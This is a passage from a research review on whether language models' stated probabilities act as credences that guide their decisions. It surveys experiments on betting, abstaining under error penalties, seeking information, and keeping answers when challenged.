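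The measures also differ, which probably matters more. A model that always backed the likelier outcome could often fail Pal and colleagues' test. But its decisions would depend entirely on its credence, so they would be monotone, and Smolin and Wilder's formula would fit them well with a threshold of 50 percent. Pal and colleagues' measure tests whether a model both has a credence and uses the odds correctly, whereas concordance and monotonicity require only that it have a credence.

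A market price also makes for a harder test than a fixed threshold. The crowd's forecast is often close to any sensible forecast, so an error of a few points in the stated probability can reverse the implied bet. Smolin and Wilder's thresholds were the same for every patient, and many patients' probabilities would be well above or below them. The models in the betting experiment saw the price just before they bet and may have changed their estimates in response. Neither Smolin and Wilder nor Yamin and colleagues showed the models anyone else's forecast.

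Finally, Pal and colleagues told the models which utility function to maximize. This works only if the models comply. Sun and colleagues cite a second 2026 paper by Yamin and others, which found that models tend to fall back on their own preferences instead of adopting those a user specifies. A model that did this could make bets that were wrong under the utility function it was given but reasonable under its own. This would explain bets of the wrong size better than bets on the wrong side.

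Researchers could separate these explanations by giving current models the same forecasting questions, with the market price shown in some conversations and an arbitrary price in others. They could then fit Smolin and Wilder's shared formula to the bets, with the price as τ. If β were clearly positive and α close to zero, the models would be betting on their credences and using the odds correctly. If the models bet more often as z rose but their choices did not depend on τ, they would be failing to use the odds. If they did not bet more often as z rose, their bets would be unrelated to their stated probabilities.

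### Beliefs of a model and beliefs of a run

Goldstein holds that each conversation is its own agent. If so, a credence belongs to a single run, meaning the model and the text so far in one conversation. It might instead belong to the model itself, meaning its fixed parameters, or to a persona the model adopts in many conversations.

In the experiment described earlier, Smolin and Wilder compared the model as a whole with individual runs. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 stated probabilities after different stretches of reasoning about the same case, and differences between those stretches accounted for about half of the variation in the probabilities. If the stated probabilities for one patient have a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, differences in reasoning contribute a standard deviation of about 7 points, and whatever happens after the reasoning also contributes about 7. The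 stated probability can therefore still vary after a run has reasoned about a patient.

They then tested whether this variation affects decisions. For each case, they generated 20 stretches of reasoning and asked all 16 questions after each one. They predicted the decisions from the probability answers and the probability answers from the decisions, using answers that followed either the same reasoning or different reasoning about the same case. Answers after different reasoning still predicted fairly well, so runs of the same model tend to have similar beliefs. Answers after the same reasoning generally predicted better, and sometimes much better.

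So a model seems to have a typical credence about each case, and individual runs depart from it as they reason. Similarly, a person who thinks about a hard question on two different days may reach somewhat different conclusions. The improvement from shared reasoning also shows that comparing a run's choices with a probability elicited in another conversation will understate how closely those choices follow the run's own beliefs. Some of the improvement may come from the model rereading its own words, such as a remark that the disease is unlikely, but this is not an objection on the functional reading.

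The evidence comes from only two models, neither among the strongest, and it doesn't address personas. A researcher could study personas by assigning the same model different characters and checking whether its answers as one character predict its decisions as another.

### Prediction without belief

A skeptic can accept all these results and still deny that they are evidence of belief. A bank's credit score is a single number that predicts whether the bank will approve a loan, what interest it will charge and how much it will lend. Few people would say that the bank's software believes the borrower will repay. Similarly, z might be only a useful summary of a model's outputs.

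Smolin and Wilder grant that a skeptic could take this position, and they don't claim to settle the philosophical question. They reply that z is more than a summary, because it has simple, one-directional relationships with many kinds of behavior, has the formal properties that decision theory requires of a belief, and predicts decisions in forms and domains that weren't used to fit it. They argue that the more fully a model meets these conditions, the more likely evaluations and interventions based on its beliefs are to succeed. They add that models may form beliefs and respond to evidence through quite different mechanisms than people do. Yamin and colleagues say their tests can show that a stated probability is not a rational agent's belief, but can't prove that it is.

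The reply is enough for interpretationists, who ask only for good predictions. They might even accept that the bank's software has a very limited belief about the borrower. The functional reading also requires some state of the model to *guide* its choices, and good predictions don't establish this. One number could predict all 16 answers even if the model worked out each one separately, as long as it did so competently from the same patient description. To show that a shared state produces the answers, researchers would have to change that state and see whether the stated probability and the decisions change together.

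## Answering or abstaining when errors carry a stated penalty

Whenever someone asks a language model a question, it can answer or say that it doesn't know. This choice comes up in ordinary use, whereas experimenters have to set up bets and screening decisions. Some exams deduct points for wrong answers, and researchers have told language models that the same rule applies to see whether they answer only when they are confident enough.

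### The abstention threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points, and abstaining scores zero. For a model whose credence that its answer is right is p, answering is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The threshold is 50 percent for an error penalty of 1, 90.9 percent for a penalty of 10 and 99.0 percent for a penalty of 100. A model with a credence of 0.95 expects 0.90 points from answering at the lowest of these penalties and 0.45 at the middle one, but −4.05 at the highest, where it should abstain.

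Answering is therefore a bet on one's own answer, at odds of 1 to L. Smolin and Wilder's bets had thresholds of 33 percent or less, whereas large penalties test credences near 100 percent, where small differences matter a great deal. Because developers train models to answer questions, a model may answer out of habit when it would turn down an equivalent bet.

### Ten models under penalties of up to 100

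Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, call their version of this test RiskEval. They gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school math problems). The prompt stated the scoring rule, with penalties from 0 to 100, and asked for an answer and a numerical confidence. Both came in the same reply, so differences between conversations can't explain a mismatch between them.

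Two measures assess how well the decisions fit the stated confidence. *Policy consistency* is the share of decisions that match the threshold rule, given the model's stated confidence. *Normalized regret* also reflects the size of each mistake. It is the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold when the decision breaks the rule, and zero otherwise. A model that states 70 percent and answers at a penalty of 10 has an expected loss of 2.3 points. Dividing that loss by 1 + L, where L is the penalty, gives a normalized regret of 0.209, the gap between the threshold of 0.909 and the stated 0.70.

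Abstention barely changed as the penalty rose. On the two harder benchmarks, policy consistency was high up to a penalty of about 5 and then fell sharply, because a model that always answers matches the rule only while the threshold is below its usual confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to abstain made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) had reported similar behavior from leading models on GSM8K. They typically abstained less than 1 percent of the time and got more than 10 percent of the questions wrong, even when the penalty for a mistake was 100 points.

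The table shows results for seven of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Normalized utility is the average score divided by 1 + L. "Size of mismatch" is regret divided by the share of inconsistent decisions, which gives the average distance from the threshold when a model made the wrong choice.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Policy consistency | Normalized regret | Size of mismatch (points) | Utility, own decisions | Utility, threshold rule |
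|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | 0.368 | 46 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 62% | 0.117 | 31 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | 0.159 | 21 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | 12% | 0.174 | 20 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | 0.084 | 14 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 15% | 0.059 | 7 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
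| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.94 | 49% | 0.025 | 5 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The last column shows the utility each model would have had if the researchers had applied the threshold rule to its stated confidence. GPT-5-nano's would have risen from −0.69 to almost zero. Wang, Zhou and colleagues take such gains as a sign that models have useful information about their own uncertainty and fail to act on it. But all ten models scored below zero even under the rule, while a model that abstained from every question would have scored exactly zero. The gains therefore show that the models should have abstained far more often at these penalties, but not that their stated confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

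### Inflated numbers or a habit of answering

GPT-4.1-mini followed the rule in only 15 percent of cases, less often than GPT-5-nano, but its departures from the rule were much smaller. With a credence of 0.90 and a penalty of 10, answering loses only 0.1 points on average, so choosing to answer is hardly irrational. Its more serious problem was that its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 84 percentage points on average. Someone who really held such inflated beliefs would also answer nearly everything at a penalty of 10, so the model's terrible score there comes mostly from poor calibration.

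This defense doesn't work at a penalty of 100. At a credence of 0.91, the expected value of answering is 0.91 − 0.09 × 100, or about −8.1 points, and a correct answer gains only 1. The normalized regret is still only 0.08, because the measure divides by 101. A decision can therefore have a small normalized regret and still be very bad by the model's own numbers. To defend such a decision, we would have to assume that "91 percent" stands for a credence above 99 percent.

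Some of that may be true, since a model might write "90 percent" or "95 percent" for anything it treats as settled. Policy consistency doesn't account for the size of the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its decision. At a penalty of 100, a model that states 99 percent and answers has an expected loss of only a hundredth of a point, but it gets the same mark for that decision as a model that states 10 percent and answers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a model's real confidence may fit its decisions better than the number it writes.

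Coarse confidence numbers can't explain GPT-5-nano's decisions to answer when the penalty is 10. At its average confidence of 51 percent, answering loses about 4.4 points on average. Risk attitude can't explain them either, because a chooser with that confidence would answer only if a point lost mattered about a tenth as much as a point won. Marks and Vollberg's loss-aversion estimates were all at least 0.88.

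The average mismatch was under 15 points for five of the ten models and between 19 and 46 points for the others. Rounding and overconfidence could plausibly account for many of the mismatches in the first group, at least at the lower penalties. The flat abstention rates are harder to explain in either group. The models did not switch from answering to abstaining as the penalty rose, but a model that was always 91 percent sure should answer everything at a penalty of 5, where the threshold is 83 percent, and nothing at a penalty of 20, where it is 95 percent.

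The prompt may have encouraged models to answer rather than abstain. After stating the scoring rule, it told the model to provide its "best answer", as did the version that told models to use their confidence. A model could reasonably treat that instruction as the actual request and the scoring rule as background.

A habit of answering also doesn't show that a model lacks credences in its answers. It could have them but apply a very low threshold for answering, and it would then abstain too rarely for its abstentions to reveal much. Confidence did predict abstention in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), where models could choose a separate option to avoid making an error.

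### Scoring confidence across all risk preferences

A single penalty can make a confidence of 90 percent look excellent or disastrous. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, avoid choosing one. Their Behavioral Alignment Score imagines users with every possible threshold t between 0 and 1, all equally common. Each user accepts the model's answer if the stated confidence s is at least t, gaining 1 if the answer is right and losing t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. A right answer therefore earns s in total, while a wrong one earns

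−∫ from 0 to s of t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

A wrong answer loses 0.19 points at a stated confidence of 50 percent, 1.40 at 90 percent, and 3.62 at 99 percent. If the stated confidence is s and the true probability of being right is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). This is highest when s = p, as with any proper scoring rule. The quadratic score averages over the same yes-or-no decisions, but this score gives a decision with threshold t extra weight in proportion to 1/(1 − t), so a decision at 99 percent counts ten times as much as one at 90 percent.

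Wu and colleagues tested twelve models on short factual questions (SimpleQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and competition math (AIME). Every model scored above zero on the medical questions, from 0.39 to 0.76. Every model scored below zero on the factual questions, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. The math results varied most. For example, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.57 with 75 percent of its answers right, while GPT-4o scored −5.06 with 12 percent right. Larger and more accurate models generally did better, though there were many exceptions.

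The score also separates models that look similar on ordinary calibration measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium both had calibration errors of about 68 percentage points and ranked their answers about equally well, but Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26. Llama gave more wrong answers with close to 100 percent confidence. As *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) points out, a single near-certain mistake can dominate the average. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 99 to 99.9 percent, a difference few users would notice, lowers that answer's score by another 2.3 points.

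Asking Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities, and keeping the most likely one, raised its score to −0.25. Recalibrating its confidence against questions with known answers raised the score to 0.02. This is much better than −2.97, but a model that always stated zero confidence would score 0, so the benefit of recalibration on these questions was mostly that users would know to ignore the model.

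The Behavioral Alignment Score measures the quality of the decisions users would make if they trusted the model's stated confidence, not the model's own behavior. A model could get an excellent score and still answer every question whatever the penalty, so the score complements policy consistency but can't replace it.

### Telling the model the threshold

RiskEval left the models to work out the threshold from the penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating it. They argue that models invent facts partly because most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing always pays. Their remedy is to add a *confidence target* to each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90 percent confident, and explain that a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the target. For a target of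 90 percent, that is 9 points. (They list a penalty of 2 for a target of 75 percent, but their formula gives 3.)

They want developers to add such targets to the main benchmarks, since a separate test of honesty would do little if the most prominent scores still rewarded guessing. Stating the target also makes comparisons between models fairer. Without it, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does could each score higher under some penalty, and neither would have been told which penalty applied. A model that answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the target has what they call *behavioral calibration*. Researchers can check for this by comparing accuracy and errors across targets, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

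Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with a variant that gave credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for mistakes. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives the original scheme, so the threshold is the same.

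All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, unlike the models in RiskEval. Stating the rule also raised their scores. With a penalty equivalent to 1 point, GPT-5 averaged 0.18 on SimpleQA when the prompt included the rule and 0.05 when it didn't, and Grok 4 averaged 0.22 and 0.02. These models evidently adjust their answers to stated stakes. The two studies used different models, questions and wording, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

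The four models didn't adjust enough to the penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, which is a reasonable guess, but a model with accurate credences that applied the threshold badly would produce the same scores. Without a separate measure of confidence, the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations.

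### One line that matters more than the threshold

Models may also abstain more because of the prompt's wording. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models, along with eight other models of up to 32 billion parameters. Moon gave each one the same 500 factual questions, with the threshold set at 50, 75 or 90 percent. In half the conditions, an extra line told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

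| Model | No extra line, 50% | 75% | 90% | With the line, 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 70 | 68 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12 | 10 | 8 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
| Mean of the twelve versions | 24 | 20 | 19 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| Qwen3 14B | 19 | 17 | 19 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 14B | 17 | 16 | 14 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

The extra line raised average abstention at the 75 percent threshold from 20 to 91 percent. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent had almost no effect on abstention when the line was included, and slightly lowered it when the line was left out. A researcher who saw only the 91 percent figure might therefore conclude that the models were following a strict threshold.

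Abstaining at all three thresholds could be rational, since a model should do so whenever it gives its answer less than a 50 percent chance of being right. OLMo 3 did this on 483 of the 500 questions when the line was present. Its best guesses were right on only 32 percent of those questions, so many low credences would have been appropriate. Tulu 3's choices are harder to defend. At the same 75 percent threshold, it answered 96 percent of the questions without the line and 24 percent with it. Answering calls for a credence above 75 percent and abstaining calls for one below it, so for most of the questions, either the line changed the model's credences or its choices didn't follow from them.

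Moon also checked individual questions. A model that declines a question at one threshold shouldn't answer it at a higher one, unless the threshold itself changes its beliefs. Without the extra line, the twelve versions broke this rule on 13.5 percent of questions on average, and one broke it on 40 percent.

The models might have lacked a usable estimate of their chance of being right, so Moon ran a test that supplied one. The prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the threshold and asked whether to submit the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the twelve versions averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the problem contained no question or answer. Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 scored higher with the supplied probability, at 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention on ordinary questions rose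 by only about 3 points with the threshold. These two models could partly apply the rule to a number in the prompt, but this didn't carry over to their own uncertainty.

### Training abstention to follow the penalty

If models haven't learned to weigh stated penalties, training might teach them. *Honesty over Accuracy* describes training a separate model for each penalty, and each model did best when tested with the penalty it was trained on. Such a model has learned a fixed degree of caution, so its user has to switch models when the penalty changes.

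Training a single model to adjust to any stated target proved harder. In an earlier attempt, researchers varied the target from question to question and rewarded the model according to the matching penalty, but its behavior hardly changed with the target. They attributed this to the noise of learning many thresholds at once. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the training algorithm instead.

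The algorithm samples several replies to each question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two replies abstain and two are wrong. With a target of 50 percent, the rewards are 0 and −1, which become +1 and −1. With a target of 90 percent, the rewards are 0 and −9, which also become +1 and −1. In such cases, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty, so the larger penalty discourages wrong answers no more than the smaller one. The penalty's size affects the adjusted rewards only when a set of replies includes a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and such sets were rare.

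He et al. stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, the penalties for a target t close to 100 percent were enormous and could overwhelm everything else the model was learning. So they gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets during training, until a right answer scored 1 − t and a wrong one scored −t. This scaling doesn't change when answering is worthwhile, because it multiplies all the rewards for a given target by the same positive number.

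The resulting version of Qwen3 4B responds to the target. Across eight benchmarks, its abstention rate rose from about 19 percent at a target of 10 percent to about 49 percent at a target of 90 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. This is a much clearer response than Moon got by changing only the threshold in the prompt. But accuracy at the 90 percent target is still too low, because a model that answered only when its true chance of being right exceeded 90 percent would get more than 90 percent of those answers right.

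### Whether training reveals a credence or teaches a rule

The training that He and colleagues used gives some support to the view that it reveals credences, because it rewarded outcomes and never gave the model a probability to copy. The model therefore had to use some information of its own to decide which questions to drop. Accuracy rose with the target, so the model was dropping questions it was more likely to get wrong. However, it could have learned during training which kinds of question tend to lose points. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain well but doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of success.

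Moon's training experiments provide some evidence for the less flattering explanation. The training examples showed OLMo 3 7B when to answer at thresholds of 50 and 90 percent, based on the token probability it had given to its answer being correct. The trained model answered 31 percent of questions at the 50 percent threshold but only 17 percent at 30 percent, an easier threshold that wasn't in its training. Training on more thresholds produced a more sensible pattern, with 64, 27 and 5 percent of questions answered at thresholds of 30, 50 and 75 percent. Yet when asked to reply in a few words, both trained models answered more than 90 percent of questions at the 75 percent threshold. If a credence had been guiding the decision, a request for a short reply shouldn't have stopped it from doing so.

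Moon also trained a control on labels from a different model. OLMo chose questions no better when trained on its own labels than when trained on the other model's. Moon concludes that OLMo learned which questions are generally hard, since its own labels should have helped more if it had learned to use its own confidence. Qwen2.5 7B's own labels did work slightly better, but that result comes from a single training run.

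A model that has learned which questions are hard may still have a credence about its own answer. A student who lowers her confidence because most people fail a certain type of question is forming a reasonable belief about her own answer. On the functional reading, a model's trained estimate would count as a credence if it guided the model's choices across different situations. But because training produced this credence, it would be little evidence of whether the model had one before that training.

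To test whether the credences came first, researchers could record a model's stated probabilities before training it on penalties. If the model already had credences and lacked only the rule for using them, those probabilities should predict the order in which it stops answering questions as the penalty rises, and a little training should be enough. It should also apply the rule to bets on events, where it isn't judging its own answers. The hail experiment by Sun and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that this would work, because training on decisions made the decisions much better but barely improved the stated probabilities.

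## Looking up an answer, and keeping it when challenged

A model that is uncertain about its answer can run a search, order a medical test or ask the user a question before it answers or abstains. Decision theorists call the benefit of doing so the *value of information*, which is the expected utility of deciding with the information minus the expected utility of deciding now. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

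Suppose a model has a credence of c in its answer, a wrong answer loses V points, and a search that always finds the right answer costs k points. Answering now loses (1 − c)V on average, so searching pays when

(1 − c)V > k, or equivalently c < 1 − k/V

With V = 10 and k = 1, the model should search whenever its credence is below 90 percent. A search uses 1 point and saves an average of 3 points when the credence is 70 percent, but only half a point when it is 95 percent.

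Most studies of searching don't state the penalty for a search or for an error. Without those values, a model that searches only when its confidence is below 30 percent would be behaving sensibly if it treated a search as 70 percent as bad as an error. A researcher who doesn't know the ratio of the two penalties can check only whether the model searches more often as its confidence falls, and even this assumes that the ratio is the same for every question.

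### Searching for trivia answers

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues ran this check on the same seven models in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), a later version of their paper on betting. They measured each model's confidence in its answers to 400 factual questions from TriviaQA. In a separate conversation, they asked each question again and offered a search tool, which they described as reliably correct and told the model to use only if it was unsure.

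They sorted the questions by confidence into ten equal groups and calculated the share of questions in each group that the model answered without searching. If a model searched less at every step up in confidence, the rank correlation between confidence and that share would be 1. Most of the correlations were positive, but those for Mistral's stated probabilities and Llama's token probabilities were close to zero.

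With only ten groups, a model whose searches were unrelated to its confidence would still score above 0.33 or below −0.33 about a third of the time. The correlation also ignores the size of the change. If a model rarely searched, its groups would differ by only one or two searched questions, so its score would be mostly noise. These problems don't explain as easily why models sometimes answered without searching when their measured confidence was near zero. The search was free and reliable, so either the measure failed to capture the model's credence or the model wasn't acting on it.

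### Paying an expert of known accuracy

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models, with reasoning switched off, a choice between answering a multiple-choice question and taking an expert's answer. A right answer earned 1 point from either source and a wrong one earned zero, but consulting the expert deducted a stated number of points. Consulting gives a higher expected score when the model's confidence is below the expert's accuracy minus the deduction. If the expert is right 80 percent of the time and the deduction is 0.1 points, the model should consult when its confidence is below 70 percent. Because the deduction is stated, this threshold can be tested.

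All seven models consulted the expert more often when they were less confident, but the expert's accuracy and the penalty for consulting made little difference. With no penalty, raising the expert's accuracy from 60 to 95 percent should have increased consultation by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from −4.3 to +5.6 points. At the highest penalty, a right answer from the expert scored less than a wrong answer from the model, yet the models still consulted the expert on 21 to 94 percent of trials. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 clearly consulted the expert more than half the time at that penalty.

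The models' poor choices are partly due to errors in arithmetic. When the seven models were given only accuracies and costs, without a question to answer, they picked the better action 59 to 69 percent of the time. When they were given the expected score of each action, they picked the better one 83 to nearly 100 percent of the time.

The link with confidence might also come from how You and colleagues recorded choices. The models replied with a digit from 1 to 4 to answer or 5 to consult the expert, and a choice counted as a consultation when 5 was the most likely digit. Suppose a model gives 5 a probability of 0.3 on every question and divides the other 0.7 among the four answers in proportion to its confidence in each. It will consult whenever its confidence in its top answer is below 0.3/0.7, or about 43 percent, regardless of the expert. This would explain why confidence affected the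 choices and the terms of the offer hardly did. On the functional reading, confidence would still guide the choice, but in a very rigid way.

In another experiment, a program chose between each model's answer and the expert's by comparing their expected scores. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than letting the models choose. But the program did just as well using each model's average accuracy instead of its stated confidence in each answer, so the confidence in individual answers didn't improve the program's score.

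### Medical tests and clarifying questions

A medical test is worth ordering only if its result could change the decision, so confidence in the diagnosis alone can't settle whether to order one. Suppose a doctor gives a disease a 30 percent chance, treats above 50 percent, and loses 1 point for treating a healthy patient or failing to treat a sick one. A test has a 25 percent chance of raising her credence to 75 percent and otherwise lowers it to 15 percent. It cuts her expected loss from 0.30 to 0.175. If the test could move her credence only to 45 or 25 percent, she wouldn't treat either way, so the test would be worth nothing. To judge a model's choice of test, a researcher therefore needs the model's probabilities for the test results as well as for the disease.

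In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), a model stated disease probabilities as it ordered tests, and its average probability for the true disease rose from 0.68 to 0.91. Among laboratory tests, those named in medical guidelines raised it most. For example, lipase and amylase raised it by 0.42 in pancreatitis. The model ordered informative tests, but it could have chosen them by following the guidelines for a patient's symptoms, regardless of the probabilities it held.

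*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested only the decision to stop gathering evidence. Nine models worked through 1,050 cases, each with about 26 findings shown one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. At each step, the researchers copied the conversation and read the model's probabilities for each diagnosis from the copy, so the measurement did not affect the original run. Three other language models had marked the point at which the findings singled out one diagnosis.

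Qwen3 8B committed before that point in 99 percent of cases and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 25 percent. With reasoning switched on, all seven models tested that way committed early at least 94 percent of the time. This needn't be a gap between belief and action, since a model that is wrongly certain has no reason to wait. Qwen3 8B with reasoning was right only 11 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 90 percentage points, so it must have been almost certain of nearly every answer. (The reasoning may already have named a diagnosis, which would inflate the token probabilities.)

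Reordering the early findings gives better evidence of a gap. It changed the outcome in 29 to 53 percent of cases. When both orders reached the point of sufficient evidence, the model's probabilities at that point were nearly the same, yet the outcomes often differed. So something besides the current probabilities affected the decision. In some of these cases, the model gave a diagnosis in one order and none in the other, which might reflect willingness to commit more than a change of mind.

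Whether a model asks a clarifying question depends on how likely it thinks each reading of the request is. A model may know the figures for two different years and be unsure which year the user means. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives an example in which a standard model answers such a question at once and mixes up the two. The model may have been confident in its reading, but a trained habit of answering is also a serious possibility, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points to this habit too. The model might also think that a question would annoy the user. Under the rule in *Value of Information* (2026), an agent asks only when the expected gain exceeds the burden of asking, so a model that thought the burden was high would be justified in not asking. Researchers could separate these causes by telling the model how large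 the burden is and, in another conversation, asking it how likely each reading is.

### Choosing experiments

Scientific experiments involve many more choices than a single search. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on finding the best candidate in seven sets of proteins, reactions and materials. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a small batch of experiments and then saw the results.

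They estimated its beliefs in two ways. GPT-5-mini inferred the "stated" beliefs by reading the model's reasoning and output and assigning each ingredient a probability of belonging to the best candidate. The "action" beliefs came from how often each ingredient appeared in the batch, smoothed toward an even spread. If three of five experiments use the same one of four possible ligands, that ligand's raw share is 60 percent. The formula gives this share a weight of 5/9 and the 25 percent expected from an even spread a weight of 4/9, for an inferred belief of 44 percent.

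The two estimates had a correlation of 0.76 across more than 670,000 pairs. This is weaker evidence of credence than it sounds, because GPT-5-mini assigned the "stated" probabilities and could see what the model had chosen. The model's reasoning also came in the same response as its choice. Akke and colleagues reply that GPT-5-mini often gave considerable probability to candidates the model had passed over. That makes it less likely that GPT-5-mini simply copied the choice, but separate conversations would be a stronger safeguard.

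Their test of how beliefs changed over time doesn't depend on the correlation. By the law of iterated expectation, a rational chooser can't predict the direction of her next change of belief. The models' beliefs failed this test under both estimates. When an ingredient had a high probability, that probability tended to fall after the next results, even with a correction for noise in the estimates. This suggests that the models had overreacted to earlier data.

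The models' choices also didn't follow uncertainty much. Their reasoning mentioned exploration in 92 percent of cases, but they kept proposing candidates close to ones they had already tested. How strongly the reasoning favored exploring did not correlate with how unusual or novel the proposals were. Telling the models to explore didn't help. Giving them a statistical tool helped somewhat, and removing the list of past results from the prompt helped more. The models therefore seem to have had trouble finding informative experiments when the prompt included those results. It would probably be wrong to infer from their choices that they placed no value on information.

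### Keeping an answer under challenge

In Pal and colleagues' third experiment, the model received information it had not asked for. After it answered a question, the user told it, for example, that the answer was incorrect. A model guided by its credences should keep its answer more often when it was initially more confident. The four question sets covered the output of computer code, short facts (SimpleQA), graduate science (GPQA) and school math (GSM-Symbolic). The table shows the rank correlation between confidence and keeping the answer. The last column uses sampled confidence, which Pal and colleagues measured only for the open models.

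| Model | Code | SimpleQA | GPQA | Math | Average, token probability | Average, sampled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.88 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.56 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.17 | 0.57 | 0.44 | |
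| Mistral Small | 0.35 | 0.81 | −0.47 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.16 | −0.89 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

The GPT models did well here, although they had often bet on the wrong side. Llama's result on SimpleQA depended heavily on how confidence was measured. The correlation between its confidence and its decisions to keep or change an answer was −0.89 with token probabilities and 0.64 with sampled confidence. The decisions were the same in both cases, so at least one of these must be a poor measure of whatever guided them.

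Across all three designs, Pal and colleagues found that consistency between confidence and action had an average correlation of 0.51 with task performance and 0.17 with calibration. Neither average is precise, because each combines eight rank correlations across only seven models, and those for calibration ranged from −0.46 to 0.69. A weak link with calibration is also unsurprising for searches and challenges, because the consistency score there depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size.

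### Evidence and deference

A challenge is also evidence that the answer is wrong. Suppose users object to 60 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones. After an objection, a model with a credence of 0.8 in its answer should lower it to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.12), or 40 percent, and switch if there are only two possible answers. A model with a credence of 0.9 should lower it only to 60 percent and keep its answer. If every objection carries the same weight, objections change how confident the model must be to keep an answer, but not the order in which it gives up its answers. The same holds for a fixed habit of searching or a fixed tendency to defer, unless it is strong enough to decide every case, which would leave no order to measure. None of these can explain a negative correlation like Llama's unless its strength varies from question to question.

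Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, controlled the strength of the evidence by stating how accurate an adviser was. Models chose between two latitudes for a city, then received advice attributed to another language model. With two options, a Bayesian changes her answer only when an opposing adviser's accuracy exceeds her credence in that answer. With advisers of 50, 60 and 70 percent accuracy, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer half the time at initial confidences of 77, 92 and 96 percent, respectively. It responded to both its own confidence and the adviser's accuracy, but it changed its answer far too easily, often even when the adviser was no better than chance.

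Those figures come from conversations that hid the model's first answer. When the answer was visible, opposing advice changed it 39 percent of the time instead of 85 percent. Seeing its own answer gives a model no new evidence about the city, so the difference reflects a preference for sticking with an earlier choice. Pal and colleagues left the first answer visible in their challenges, so this preference could have affected their results too.

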